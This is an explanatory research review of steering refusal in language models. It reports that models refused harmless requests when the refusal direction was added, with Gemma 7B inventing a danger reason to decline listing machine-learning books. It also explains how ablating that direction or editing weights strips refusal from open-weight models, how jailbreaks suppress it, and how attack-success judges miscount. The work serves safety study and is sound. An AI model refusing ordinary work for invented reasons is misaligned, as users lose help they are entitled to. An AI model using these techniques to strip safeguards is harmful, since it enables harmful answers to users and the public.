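# Steering refusal in language models: representation engineering, the refusal direction, SCAV and angular steering compared

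## What is activation steering, and why use it on refusal?

Activation steering controls a language model by changing its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the weights it learned in training. An engineer runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, records the activations for each set, and finds a direction that separates them. The engineer then shifts the model's activations along that direction as it writes. Researchers have used this method to steer models towards cheerful text and away from toxic language, and to make chat models more or less likely to refuse requests.

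The push has a size as well as a direction, and many of the problems come from its size. A small push may change nothing, while a large one can turn the output into nonsense. A push that makes a model refuse to help with a crime may also make it refuse to help with homework.

### From tokens to activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most chat models today are transformers, a type of neural network that processes tokens through a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, the list has 1,600 entries.

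Each layer then does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect a "river" two words before. Its feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on:

after attention: x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

after the MLP: x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

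The residual stream is the running vector that each layer adds to, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Because layers only add to the stream, what an early layer writes can still reach a late one. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, found that models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, where later layers read them. An engineer who adds a vector at a middle layer changes the stream in the same way a layer does, and later layers take the result as their input.

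After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so steering can act on every token of a reply.

### Why refusal

Training on large amounts of text produces a model that continues text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on example replies or on people's preferences between replies, until it follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. When someone sends the model a request, a template adds markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) study the activations at the markers after the request, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet begun to reply.

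This training fails in two ways. First, inputs called jailbreaks can get a model to answer requests it learned to refuse. Some are stories or role-play, and others are strings of characters found by a computer search. Second, the model may over-refuse, turning down harmless requests such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Training harder against jailbreaks risks more over-refusal, and each attempt to balance the two by retraining requires a new training run.

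Steering is meant to make the strength of a behavior adjustable. It saves only minutes of computing time over fine-tuning, at least for small models. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two graphics processors. Making a steering vector took under five minutes on one. Steering is faster because it skips the backward pass, the memory-intensive half of training that calculates how to change each weight. Its other advantages probably matter more. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) notes that steering usually needs little data and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An operator can therefore switch a vector off, or change its strength from one request to the next.

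Braun focuses on steering's unreliability. A vector that works on average may have no effect on a particular input, or the opposite of the intended effect, and some behaviours hardly respond to steering at all. This is a serious defect in a safety measure, because an attacker needs only the inputs on which it fails.

Refusal is a convenient test case because lists of harmful and harmless requests are easy to find and a refusal is usually easy to spot. But the operation that strengthens refusal also weakens it when the sign is reversed, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the access to its internals that steering requires. Many of the experiments measured the effect of steering by switching refusal off.

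### Length, projection and angle

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the geometry. Suppose an activation is h = (2, 3, 6). By Pythagoras, its length is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. Changing an activation along the refusal direction makes the model refuse more or less. In this example, that direction is d = (1, 0, 0), which has length 1.

The projection of h on d measures how far h extends in the direction of d. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 2×1 + 3×0 + 6×0 = 2. Dividing the projection by the length of h, which is 7, gives the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 2/7, or about 0.29, so the angle is about 73 degrees. A cosine is 1 when h points in the same direction as d, 0 when the two are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

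The simplest form of steering, activation addition, adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αd

The number α is the steering coefficient. With α = 3, the activation becomes (5, 3, 6). Its projection rises from 2 to 5, its length rises from 7 to about 8.4, and the angle falls from 73 degrees to about 53.

This example shows two problems with adding a fixed vector. The first is that the method ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) names as a major limitation. If another request starts at (−4, 3, 6), the same coefficient leaves its projection negative, at −1, while the projection of h rises to 5. The second is that activations differ in length between layers, so a coefficient that works at one layer can be far too weak or far too strong at another. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) plotted the length of activations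 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that it grows steeply from layer to layer. If h were ten times as long, (20, 30, 60), adding 3 along d would turn it by only about two degrees.

### Concepts as directions

Activation steering assumes that a concept like refusal has a direction. This is an application of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", so a single direction seems to represent gender. This pattern is less reliable than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

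"Linear" also covers three claims, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates: a probe (a linear classifier trained on activations) can detect the concept, adding a vector can change the output, and the whole activation is a sum of concept directions. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second, because a probe may detect information that the model never uses, while steering needs a direction that affects what the model does.

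The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear, looks false. Models represent the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak version says only that some features are linear, and refusal steering requires only that refusal be one of them. Lee and colleagues list refusal among the features for which researchers have reported linear evidence, in one Qwen and one Llama 2 model. They also stress that any such finding is specific to a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. The definition can determine whether a feature looks linear. Probes of a network trained on the board game Othello reached 62–75% accuracy when researchers classified pieces as black or white, and 99% when they classified them as "mine" or "yours".

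We can find the direction by subtracting activations. A single activation mixes the topic, grammar, language and much else. If two prompts differ only in the property of interest, subtracting one activation from the other cancels what they share. With many prompts, we can average the activations in each group before subtracting. Suppose activations average (5, 3, 6) on harmful requests and (1, 3, 6) on harmless ones. The difference in means is (4, 0, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives (1, 0, 0), the d used in the example.

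How well the direction isolates the target concept depends on the prompts. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which the two versions differed by a single answer letter. Harmful and harmless requests are harder to match because they also differ in vocabulary and subject, and averaging removes only the differences that vary at random. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other factors that occur together with the target in the data can contaminate the direction. Networks also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that pushing on one feature may therefore disturb others.

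### How the methods developed

Before chat models existed, image researchers had already made generated faces smile by adding a "smile" vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues applied a very simple version of this method to language models in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt. With a vector for weddings, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding words, against about 2% without it. In other tests, on the OPT model, a vector against toxicity cut the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

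Later that year, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out a broader programme for reading and controlling concepts in a model's activations. Panickssery and colleagues then replaced the single pair with hundreds of pairs, called the method contrastive activation addition, and tested it on seven behaviours, including refusal. Adding the vector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. These results came from multiple-choice questions, however, and Arditi and colleagues note that the vector did not control refusal in longer replies. In 2024, they traced refusal to one direction in each of 13 chat models. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCAV,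 which uses a classifier to calculate how to change the activations for each prompt. In 2025, Vu and Nguyen introduced angular steering, which rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them.

### Scoring the results

To find out whether steering worked, researchers have to sort many replies into refusals and compliant answers. The easiest way is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A reply that contains one counts as a refusal, and every other reply counts as a compliant answer.

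That rule works badly for steering experiments because a strong enough push makes a model produce gibberish, which contains no apology and so counts as a success. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the keyword measure they report. In their tests on Llama 2 7B, an earlier activation-based method called JRE scored 80% by keywords on one set of harmful requests. GPT-4, acting as judge, found useful content in 68% of the replies and flaws such as repetition or inconsistency in 70%. Keyword matching can also undercount successes. On the same requests, representation engineering scored 70% by keywords, while GPT-4 judged that 90% of its replies gave a relevant answer. A likely reason, given in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), is that some models open with "I'm sorry" and then help anyway.

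Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies to jailbreak prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated success by 0.484 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking. The HarmBench classifier, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to recognise harmful behaviour, was off by 0.013. The paper's own judge, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply by how specific and convincing it is, so gibberish also scores zero.

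Researchers still use phrase lists because they are free to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its main measure for some 215,000 replies, though it also reports results from a language-model judge. Choosing a phrase list over a judge can reverse a conclusion. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues translated harmful requests into rarely used languages. The attack's success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by a judge following StrongREJECT's criteria. For one model, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English.

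Better judges still make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, checked six of them against human labels on 400 replies. HarmBench matched the human labels 88.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5%, and JADES, the best of the six, 92.3%. A gap of a few points between two steering methods means little if different judges scored them.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer according to such a judge. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also uses the term for harmless requests, where a low rate means that steering has made the model refuse them, which in a defence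 counts as over-refusal.

None of these figures measures whether the model still works. Researchers check this with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive word in a text and high when it assigns low probability. Vu and Nguyen used the unsteered model to compute the perplexity of the steered model's output, where a sharp rise indicates broken text. In their tests, perplexity fell below its normal level at settings where the models answered harmful requests, so a low value guarantees little beyond fluency. Researchers also rerun standard exams in general knowledge, science and arithmetic to see whether accuracy drops. Vu and Nguyen used shortened versions with 100 questions each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points.

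## What did the experiments on a single refusal direction show?

Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream. Models answered harmful requests that they normally refuse when the researchers removed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. Both results held in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Developers had aligned some of these models with example replies and others with people's preferences between replies, so the pattern does not seem to come from a single alignment method.

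### Choosing one vector from many

The team took 128 harmful requests from public collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They kept another 32 of each for validation. At every layer and every template token after the request, they computed the difference in means, r, which points from the harmless average to the harmful one.

A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate vectors. A vector can separate the two sets of requests without controlling the reply, so the team tested how each candidate affected the model's behavior.

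Generating and judging full replies for every candidate would take a long time, so the researchers scored only the first token of the reply. Refusals tend to open with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If p is the probability that the reply starts with one of these, the score is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero when p is 50%, positive when a refusal is more likely than not, and about 2.2 when p is 90%.

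They picked the vector whose removal lowered this score most on the harmful validation requests, considering only candidates that passed three checks. Adding the vector had to raise the average score on harmless requests above zero. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two probability distributions) below 0.1. The vector also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where removing it might only suppress the word "I".

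This procedure chooses a vector that works on the validation requests, so good results on those requests were partly due to how the vector was chosen. Tests on requests that the search had not used give stronger evidence.

### Adding the direction and removing it

Activation addition uses r as it stands, for every token, at the one layer that r came from:

h′ = h + r

Directional ablation uses d, which is r scaled to length 1, and subtracts from each activation its projection on d:

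h′ = h − (d · h)d

In the earlier example, the difference in means was (4, 0, 0), or 4d, and the activation was h = (2, 3, 6). Adding the difference in means to h gives (6, 3, 6), which has length √(36 + 9 + 36) = 9. The cosine of its angle with d is 6/9, so the angle falls from about 73 degrees to about 48. Ablation subtracts the projection of h onto d, which is 2d, and leaves (0, 3, 6), at 90 degrees to d.

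The team added the vector at a single layer but ablated the direction at every layer. An added vector stays in the residual stream, where later layers can read it. If the direction were removed at only one layer, any later layer could write it back in.

Neither operation has a coefficient to tune. Ablation removes an activation's whole component along d, which is 2 for h but 5 for an activation of (5, 3, 6). Addition always adds the raw mean difference, so the training prompts fix its strength. One reason to use this strength is that it moves the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. In the example, adding 4d moves (1, 3, 6) to (5, 3, 6). The selection step also tends to pick vectors that work at this strength, since a vector that had to be doubled before it caused refusals would fail the first check.

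Another way to try to stop refusals is to subtract r. This would move the harmful average to the harmless one, but it would also move the harmless average to (−3, 3, 6), where neither kind of request normally lies. Ablation moves the harmless average only from (1, 3, 6) to (0, 3, 6). Arditi and colleagues found that subtraction also stopped refusals but harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text more than ablation did. From then on, they used ablation to stop refusals, though it did poorly in some later comparisons of steering methods.

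### Is the direction necessary, and is it sufficient?

The team tested whether refusal depends on the direction by ablating it while the models answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. They searched the replies for stock refusal phrases and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether each reply was harmful. Refusals fell sharply in all 13 models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the refusal rate dropped from 95% to 1%.

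To test whether the direction r alone could cause refusals, the researchers added it while the models answered 100 harmless Alpaca requests, and the models began to refuse these too. Some refusals included invented reasons. In an early run, Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning, saying that the subject could be used for malicious purposes.

In the April 2026 case study *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Stephen Cheng, Sarah Wiegreffe and Dinesh Manocha repeated both tests on three newer models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They subtracted the vector instead of ablating it as the original team had. The models answered at least 99% of harmless requests without steering, but only 0–3% with the vector added. Subtracting the vector raised the share of JailbreakBench requests that drew unsafe replies from 0–4% to 80–85%. The finding therefore also holds in newer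 models, although these replications cover only small ones.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Gemma's excuse about machine learning would make sense if the added vector represented something like "this is dangerous" and the model refused as a result. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of its effect, and they accept that it may represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name. They also regard their method of finding it as rough, but enough to prove that such a direction exists. Their result does not show that there is only one, and later papers report several. One of these, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), separates refusing for lack of knowledge from refusing for safety.

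The 2024 paper also showed that anyone who holds a model's weights can make the removal of the refusal direction permanent. In Qwen 1.8B, a string of characters that worked as a jailbreak weakened the refusal direction in the model's activations, so some jailbreaks probably work by suppressing it.

### What removal left intact

The result would mean little if ablation stopped refusals by damaging the model in general, so the team gave standard exams to the models with the direction removed. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% in general knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% in arithmetic. Of the 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any scores outside the 99% confidence interval of the original.

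The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores on it fell consistently, for example from 61.8% to 59.5% in Llama 3 70B. Many of its questions deal with conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects models learn to refuse, so some loss is unsurprising.

These exams measure how much removing the direction impairs the model. A defence would add the direction instead, and the exam results are no evidence that adding it does as little harm. The most obvious harm is that the model would refuse everyday requests, which the sufficiency test made it do on purpose.

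System prompts complicated the picture. A system prompt is text that an operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The team removed the direction from three Llama 2 models and three Qwen models, put 159 HarmBench requests to them with and without the default system prompt, and recorded the attack success rate:

| Model, direction removed | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
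|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. These instructions may be why Llama 2 can still refuse after the direction that normally triggers refusal is removed. If so, the direction carries the habit of refusing that the model learned in training, but the model can also refuse without it. Tests of Llama 2 without a system prompt would not have shown this.

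### How an added vector turns into a refusal

The 2024 experiments changed an activation in the middle of the model and observed the reply. *What Drives Representation Steering?* explains part of what happens in between. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha treated each model as a network of connections, each running from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Counting from the steered layer onwards, Gemma 2 2B has 8,790 connections and Qwen 3 8B has 195,865. The researchers ran the same text with and without steering and estimated how far each connection moved the next token from the unsteered choice towards the steered one.

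They then kept steering active only in the most important connections and reset the others to their unsteered values. In each model, about a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing, so the vector works through a fairly small part of the model.

An attention head computes scores that determine which earlier tokens it reads, then passes on information, called values, from those tokens. Unexpectedly, steering depended much more on the values than on the scores. To separate the two, the researchers ran the model twice at each step of a reply, first without steering and then with steering but with the attention scores frozen at those from the first run. Freezing the scores reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the values instead reduced it by 64%. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting the vector produced unsafe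 replies to 80% of harmful requests, compared with 74% when the scores were frozen and 6% when the values were frozen.

So the vector changes what the heads pass on and has little influence on where they look. Some algebra makes this less surprising. Suppose a head gives weight aⱼ to token j, whose activation is xⱼ, and multiplies what it reads by a matrix W. Steering adds the same vector s to every token, and the weights sum to 1. Ignoring a rescaling step, the output is

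Σ aⱼ(xⱼ + s)W = Σ aⱼxⱼW + sW

The last term does not contain the weights, so the head passes on the same extra piece, sW, whichever tokens it reads. The researchers translated these pieces into the vocabulary words they most resemble. One head in Gemma gave "prohibition" and "forbidding", and another gave "never". In some cases, translating the steering vector itself in the same way gave only unrelated fragments.

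MLPs also contribute. Hiding the vector from them directly reduced the effect by 45%. This figure overlaps with the others because the components feed into one another. The study does not examine in depth what the MLPs do with the vector. It also steers each model at a single layer and considers only refusal, which may be unusually easy to steer.

The same researchers trained two more vectors directly for each of the smaller models, one to make the desired replies more probable and one to make them more probable relative to undesired replies. These controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, or angles of 65 to 84 degrees, yet the vectors worked through nearly the same connections, with an overlap of roughly 90% or more. A set of connections found with one vector also worked for the others, while a random set twice as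 large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

Most entries in any one vector may therefore contribute little. The researchers could set 85% to 96% of them to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, a difference-in-means vector reduced to nine of its 3,072 entries lost only about five points of attack success on the StrongREJECT requests. The choice of entries matters when so few remain, but deleting 40% of a vector's entries at random weakened the effect only slightly. This is roughly what the geometry implies, since such a vector keeps about 60% of its component along the original direction.

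So the "single" refusal direction found by a difference in means is one of many vectors that can activate the same mechanism. Much of what it contains may reflect the prompts used to compute it.

### How far the direction depends on the prompts

Researchers do not all use the same prompts or the same contrast. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) applies the difference in means to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it compares refused requests with those the models did not refuse, whereas the 2024 paper compared harmful requests with harmless ones. The two contrasts group requests differently whenever a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

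Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, measured how much the choice of examples matters. They suspected that the best examples would be those that had taught the model to refuse. They could test this on Tülu 3 8B because its developers published its training data. Their control was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was trained from the same base model but, as far as anyone outside Meta knows, not on Tülu's refusal examples.

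The researchers drew 128 requests paired with refusals and 128 paired with helpful answers from each of seven safety datasets, and computed one vector per dataset at the same layer. They scaled all the vectors to the same length, so that only direction differed. Then they subtracted each vector while the model answered harmful requests and added it while the model answered harmless ones, at a range of strengths. A vector scored a point for a request if at least one strength flipped the reply without making the text incoherent. The final score averages the success rates for subtraction and addition.

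| Source of the examples | In Tülu's training data? | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| HH-RLHF | no | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of training | no | 92.8% | 88.7% |
| CoCoNot | refusals only | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| CoCoNot, both sides from training data | yes | 65.8% | 55.2% |
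| Multiple-choice pairs, averaged over the answer | no | 45.9% | 8.9% |
| Random direction | – | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The scoring is generous, because an operator has to choose one strength and cannot try them all on every request. Even a random direction scored 18% on Tülu. But results varied widely between datasets, and the multiple-choice pairs from the work on contrastive activation addition did little better than chance on Llama. That fits the earlier observation that such vectors fail to control refusal in longer replies.

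The results support the theory about training data less than they support the general point. On average, the three datasets from Tülu's training beat the four outside ones by 6.6 percentage points on Tülu and by 9.0 on Llama. If the examples were useful because the model had trained on them, the advantage should be larger on Tülu. Much of the gap also comes from one low-scoring outside dataset, Do-Not-Answer. Without it, the gap shrinks to about one point on Tülu and four on Llama. When the researchers took both the refusals and the helpful answers for CoCoNot from Tülu's own training data, the score dropped to 65.8%.

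A clean contrast may matter more. For WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, Bodin and colleagues kept an example only if its harm label matched the reply, so that refusals went with harmful requests and answers with harmless ones. The "refusals" in Do-Not-Answer are more mixed. In one, the model is asked whether it can love or hate someone and explains that it has no emotions. An average over such examples would combine declining to help with a crime and saying that the model has no emotions. Bodin and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it would account for the dataset's low score on both models.

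The random choice of examples has a smaller effect. When the researchers drew ten random sets of 128 refusals and 128 answers from the combined pool, the scores on Tülu stayed between 94.9% and 98.1%. A vector from a random third of one dataset is typically about 7 degrees from the vector for the whole dataset. Vectors from different datasets are about 40 degrees apart on average, and adding more examples from the same source would do little to reduce that difference.

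The prompts also affect the vector's length, which matters for the 2024 convention of adding the raw mean difference once. On Tülu, the longest unscaled vector was more than twice as long as the shortest. Bodin and colleagues worked out how many multiples of each raw vector it took to make the model refuse a typical request from XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous. The multiple ranged from 0.69 to 2.46, depending mainly on the vector's length. Adding the raw vector once is therefore more than enough to cause a refusal with one dataset, but less than half of what is needed with another. The length depends on how far apart the two groups of prompts lie, which need not match how strongly an operator wants to steer.

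Steering has to be strong enough to reduce refusals without degrading the replies. When the researchers subtracted the WildGuardMix vector from Tülu in equal steps, the share of HarmBench requests that the model answered rose from 3% without steering to 13%, 39% and 80%. At the next step it reached 88%, but 18% of all replies had begun to break down into repetition, and two steps later all of them had.

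The most awkward result for anyone who hopes to use the vector as a defence is that a strength too low to affect everyday requests can already block many harmless ones that sound dangerous. With most of the vectors, Tülu began refusing a typical everyday request from Alpaca at a strength of 5 on the paper's scale. The figure was 3 for XSTest and 1 for OR-Bench, two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

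## Is refusal one direction or several?

The 2024 experiments established that changing one direction is enough to make a chat model refuse more or less. They did not establish that no other direction has this effect, or that refusal has a single dimension, so that one number captures everything a model represents about it. Other directions could have passed the same tests, so when Arditi and colleagues call their direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", it does not follow that it is the only one.

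Suppose a model refuses whenever the first two entries of an activation add up to more than 4. A harmful request gives (3, 3, 6), where those two entries sum to 6, and a harmless one gives (0, 0, 6), where they sum to 0. Setting either of the two entries to zero in the harmful activation lowers the sum to 3, so the model answers. Adding 5 to either one in the harmless activation raises the sum to 5, so the model refuses. Two directions at right angles, and every direction between them, therefore count as necessary and sufficient, even though refusal depends only on the sum.

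A second working direction would refute the claim that the refusal direction is unique, but it would not settle how many dimensions refusal has. Researchers have since found many such directions, though it is harder to determine how they differ.

### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it towards three goals: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave replies to harmless requests almost unchanged. Removing the trained direction did less damage than removing the difference in means. In Gemma 2 9B, the TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the trained direction removed, and to 52.8 with the difference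 in means removed.

The team then trained sets of directions at right angles to one another, b₁ to bₙ, and required their mixtures to work as well:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

These mixtures form a concept cone. With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. It excludes negative multiples because they would weaken refusal. To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and removed each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

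With each dimension added to a cone, more of the directions sampled from it had little effect, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, extra dimensions stopped helping after the fourth. Larger models may have room for more dimensions because their activation vectors are longer. These vectors have 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

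A cone could still be one mechanism that responds to many vectors, so Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that work independently. Orthogonality was not enough to guarantee this. Removing a trained direction orthogonal to the difference in means also lowered the activations' cosine with the difference in means in later layers, and vice versa, evidently because those layers mix the two. The researchers therefore call two directions representationally independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer.

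They found several directions that roughly met this standard, though the later ones had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together reduced refusal further, and removing four or more reduced it more than removing the difference in means did. Removing differences in means from several layers at once brought no such gain. They also found strings of text that weakened one of the independent directions, so the direction is not just an artifact of editing activations in ways that no input could.

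This is good evidence that the refusal direction isn't unique, but weaker evidence that the different directions work through separate mechanisms. In the example with the sum, changing one entry doesn't change the other, and removing both has more effect than removing one, yet both contribute to the same decision. The training also favoured similarity, because the researchers used the difference in means to generate the replies that every new direction had to reproduce. In the circuit study described earlier, vectors at wide angles to one another worked through nearly the same connections, although nobody had trained them to be independent.

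### Recognising harm and declining to help

Refusal may have two parts, judging a request harmful and declining to answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for these signals at the last token of the request and the last token of the template that follows it. The two signals can be told apart when the model makes a mistake, either answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. In these cases, activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the template grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. A harmful request that the model went on to answer therefore had activations at the end of the template similar to those of a harmless request.

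Each place yields its own direction, and adding either can make the model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer "No" or "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

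The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. When the team presented the work on the forum LessWrong, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal to answer it. The team replied that "refusal direction" describes an effect, and that the direction may simply elicit words typical of refusals. If so, the model would answer "No" even if steering had also changed its judgement of the request, so the answer doesn't show that the judgement stayed the same. The switch to "Certainly" is better evidence, because a vector that only promoted words typical of refusals would be unlikely to cause it.

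Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its harmfulness signal. A detector built on Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

Reading harm from the last token of a request can mislead. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models from 75 separate training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of the request's last token explained the readings along the harm direction. The harmful and harmless requests apparently ended differently, so the direction partly captured the endings. Zhao and colleagues used other models and supported their interpretation with the "Certainly" test, but a difference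 in means taken at that token needs such a check.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, separated the two signals in another way. They switched off the attention heads most responsible for refusal and estimated a recognition direction from harmful and harmless requests. They then estimated an execution direction from what those heads add when they are on. In early layers the two directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine near −0.9. In deep layers the cosine was near zero, about what two random vectors would have in thousands of dimensions.

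Some of the early opposition between the two directions may come from the method. The recognition direction is the harmful–harmless difference in the model without those heads, and the execution direction is essentially the same difference in the intact model minus the recognition direction. Where the subtracted term dominates, the cosine between the two directions will be strongly negative whatever the model is doing.

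In a behavioural test, Wu and colleagues gave three models 100 prompts that had both an innocent and a sinister reading, and counted how often the models treated them as harmful with and without the recognition direction added. In a separate test, they added the execution direction while the models answered ordinary Alpaca requests.

| Model | Harmful readings, without and with recognition added | Share of the steered harmful readings that ended in refusal | Ordinary requests refused with execution added |
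|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% → 42% | 9.5% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% → 74% | 93.2% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% → 96% | 93.8% | 18% |

Steering Llama towards recognising harm made its stories darker and led it to attach warnings, but it seldom refused. Mistral and Qwen nearly always refused when they read a request as harmful, so the paper's general claim that models can recognise harm without acting on it rests mainly on Llama. The last column shows that the same kind of vector that made Llama refuse almost everything had a modest effect on Qwen, so results from one model family may not hold for another. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable harmfulness and refusal directions. It treats this separation as a weakness and tries to tie the two together with fine-tuning.

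### Refusing for different reasons

Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that are incomplete or require an ability the model lacks. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees), and several pairs were close to right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or missing information.

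However, the directions had similar effects when the researchers added them. They used 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model got half of each group wrong. Whichever direction they added, Gemma refused 92–100% of the first group and 93–100% of the second. Accuracy stayed near 50% because steering corrected mistakes in the first group but caused about as many new ones in the second.

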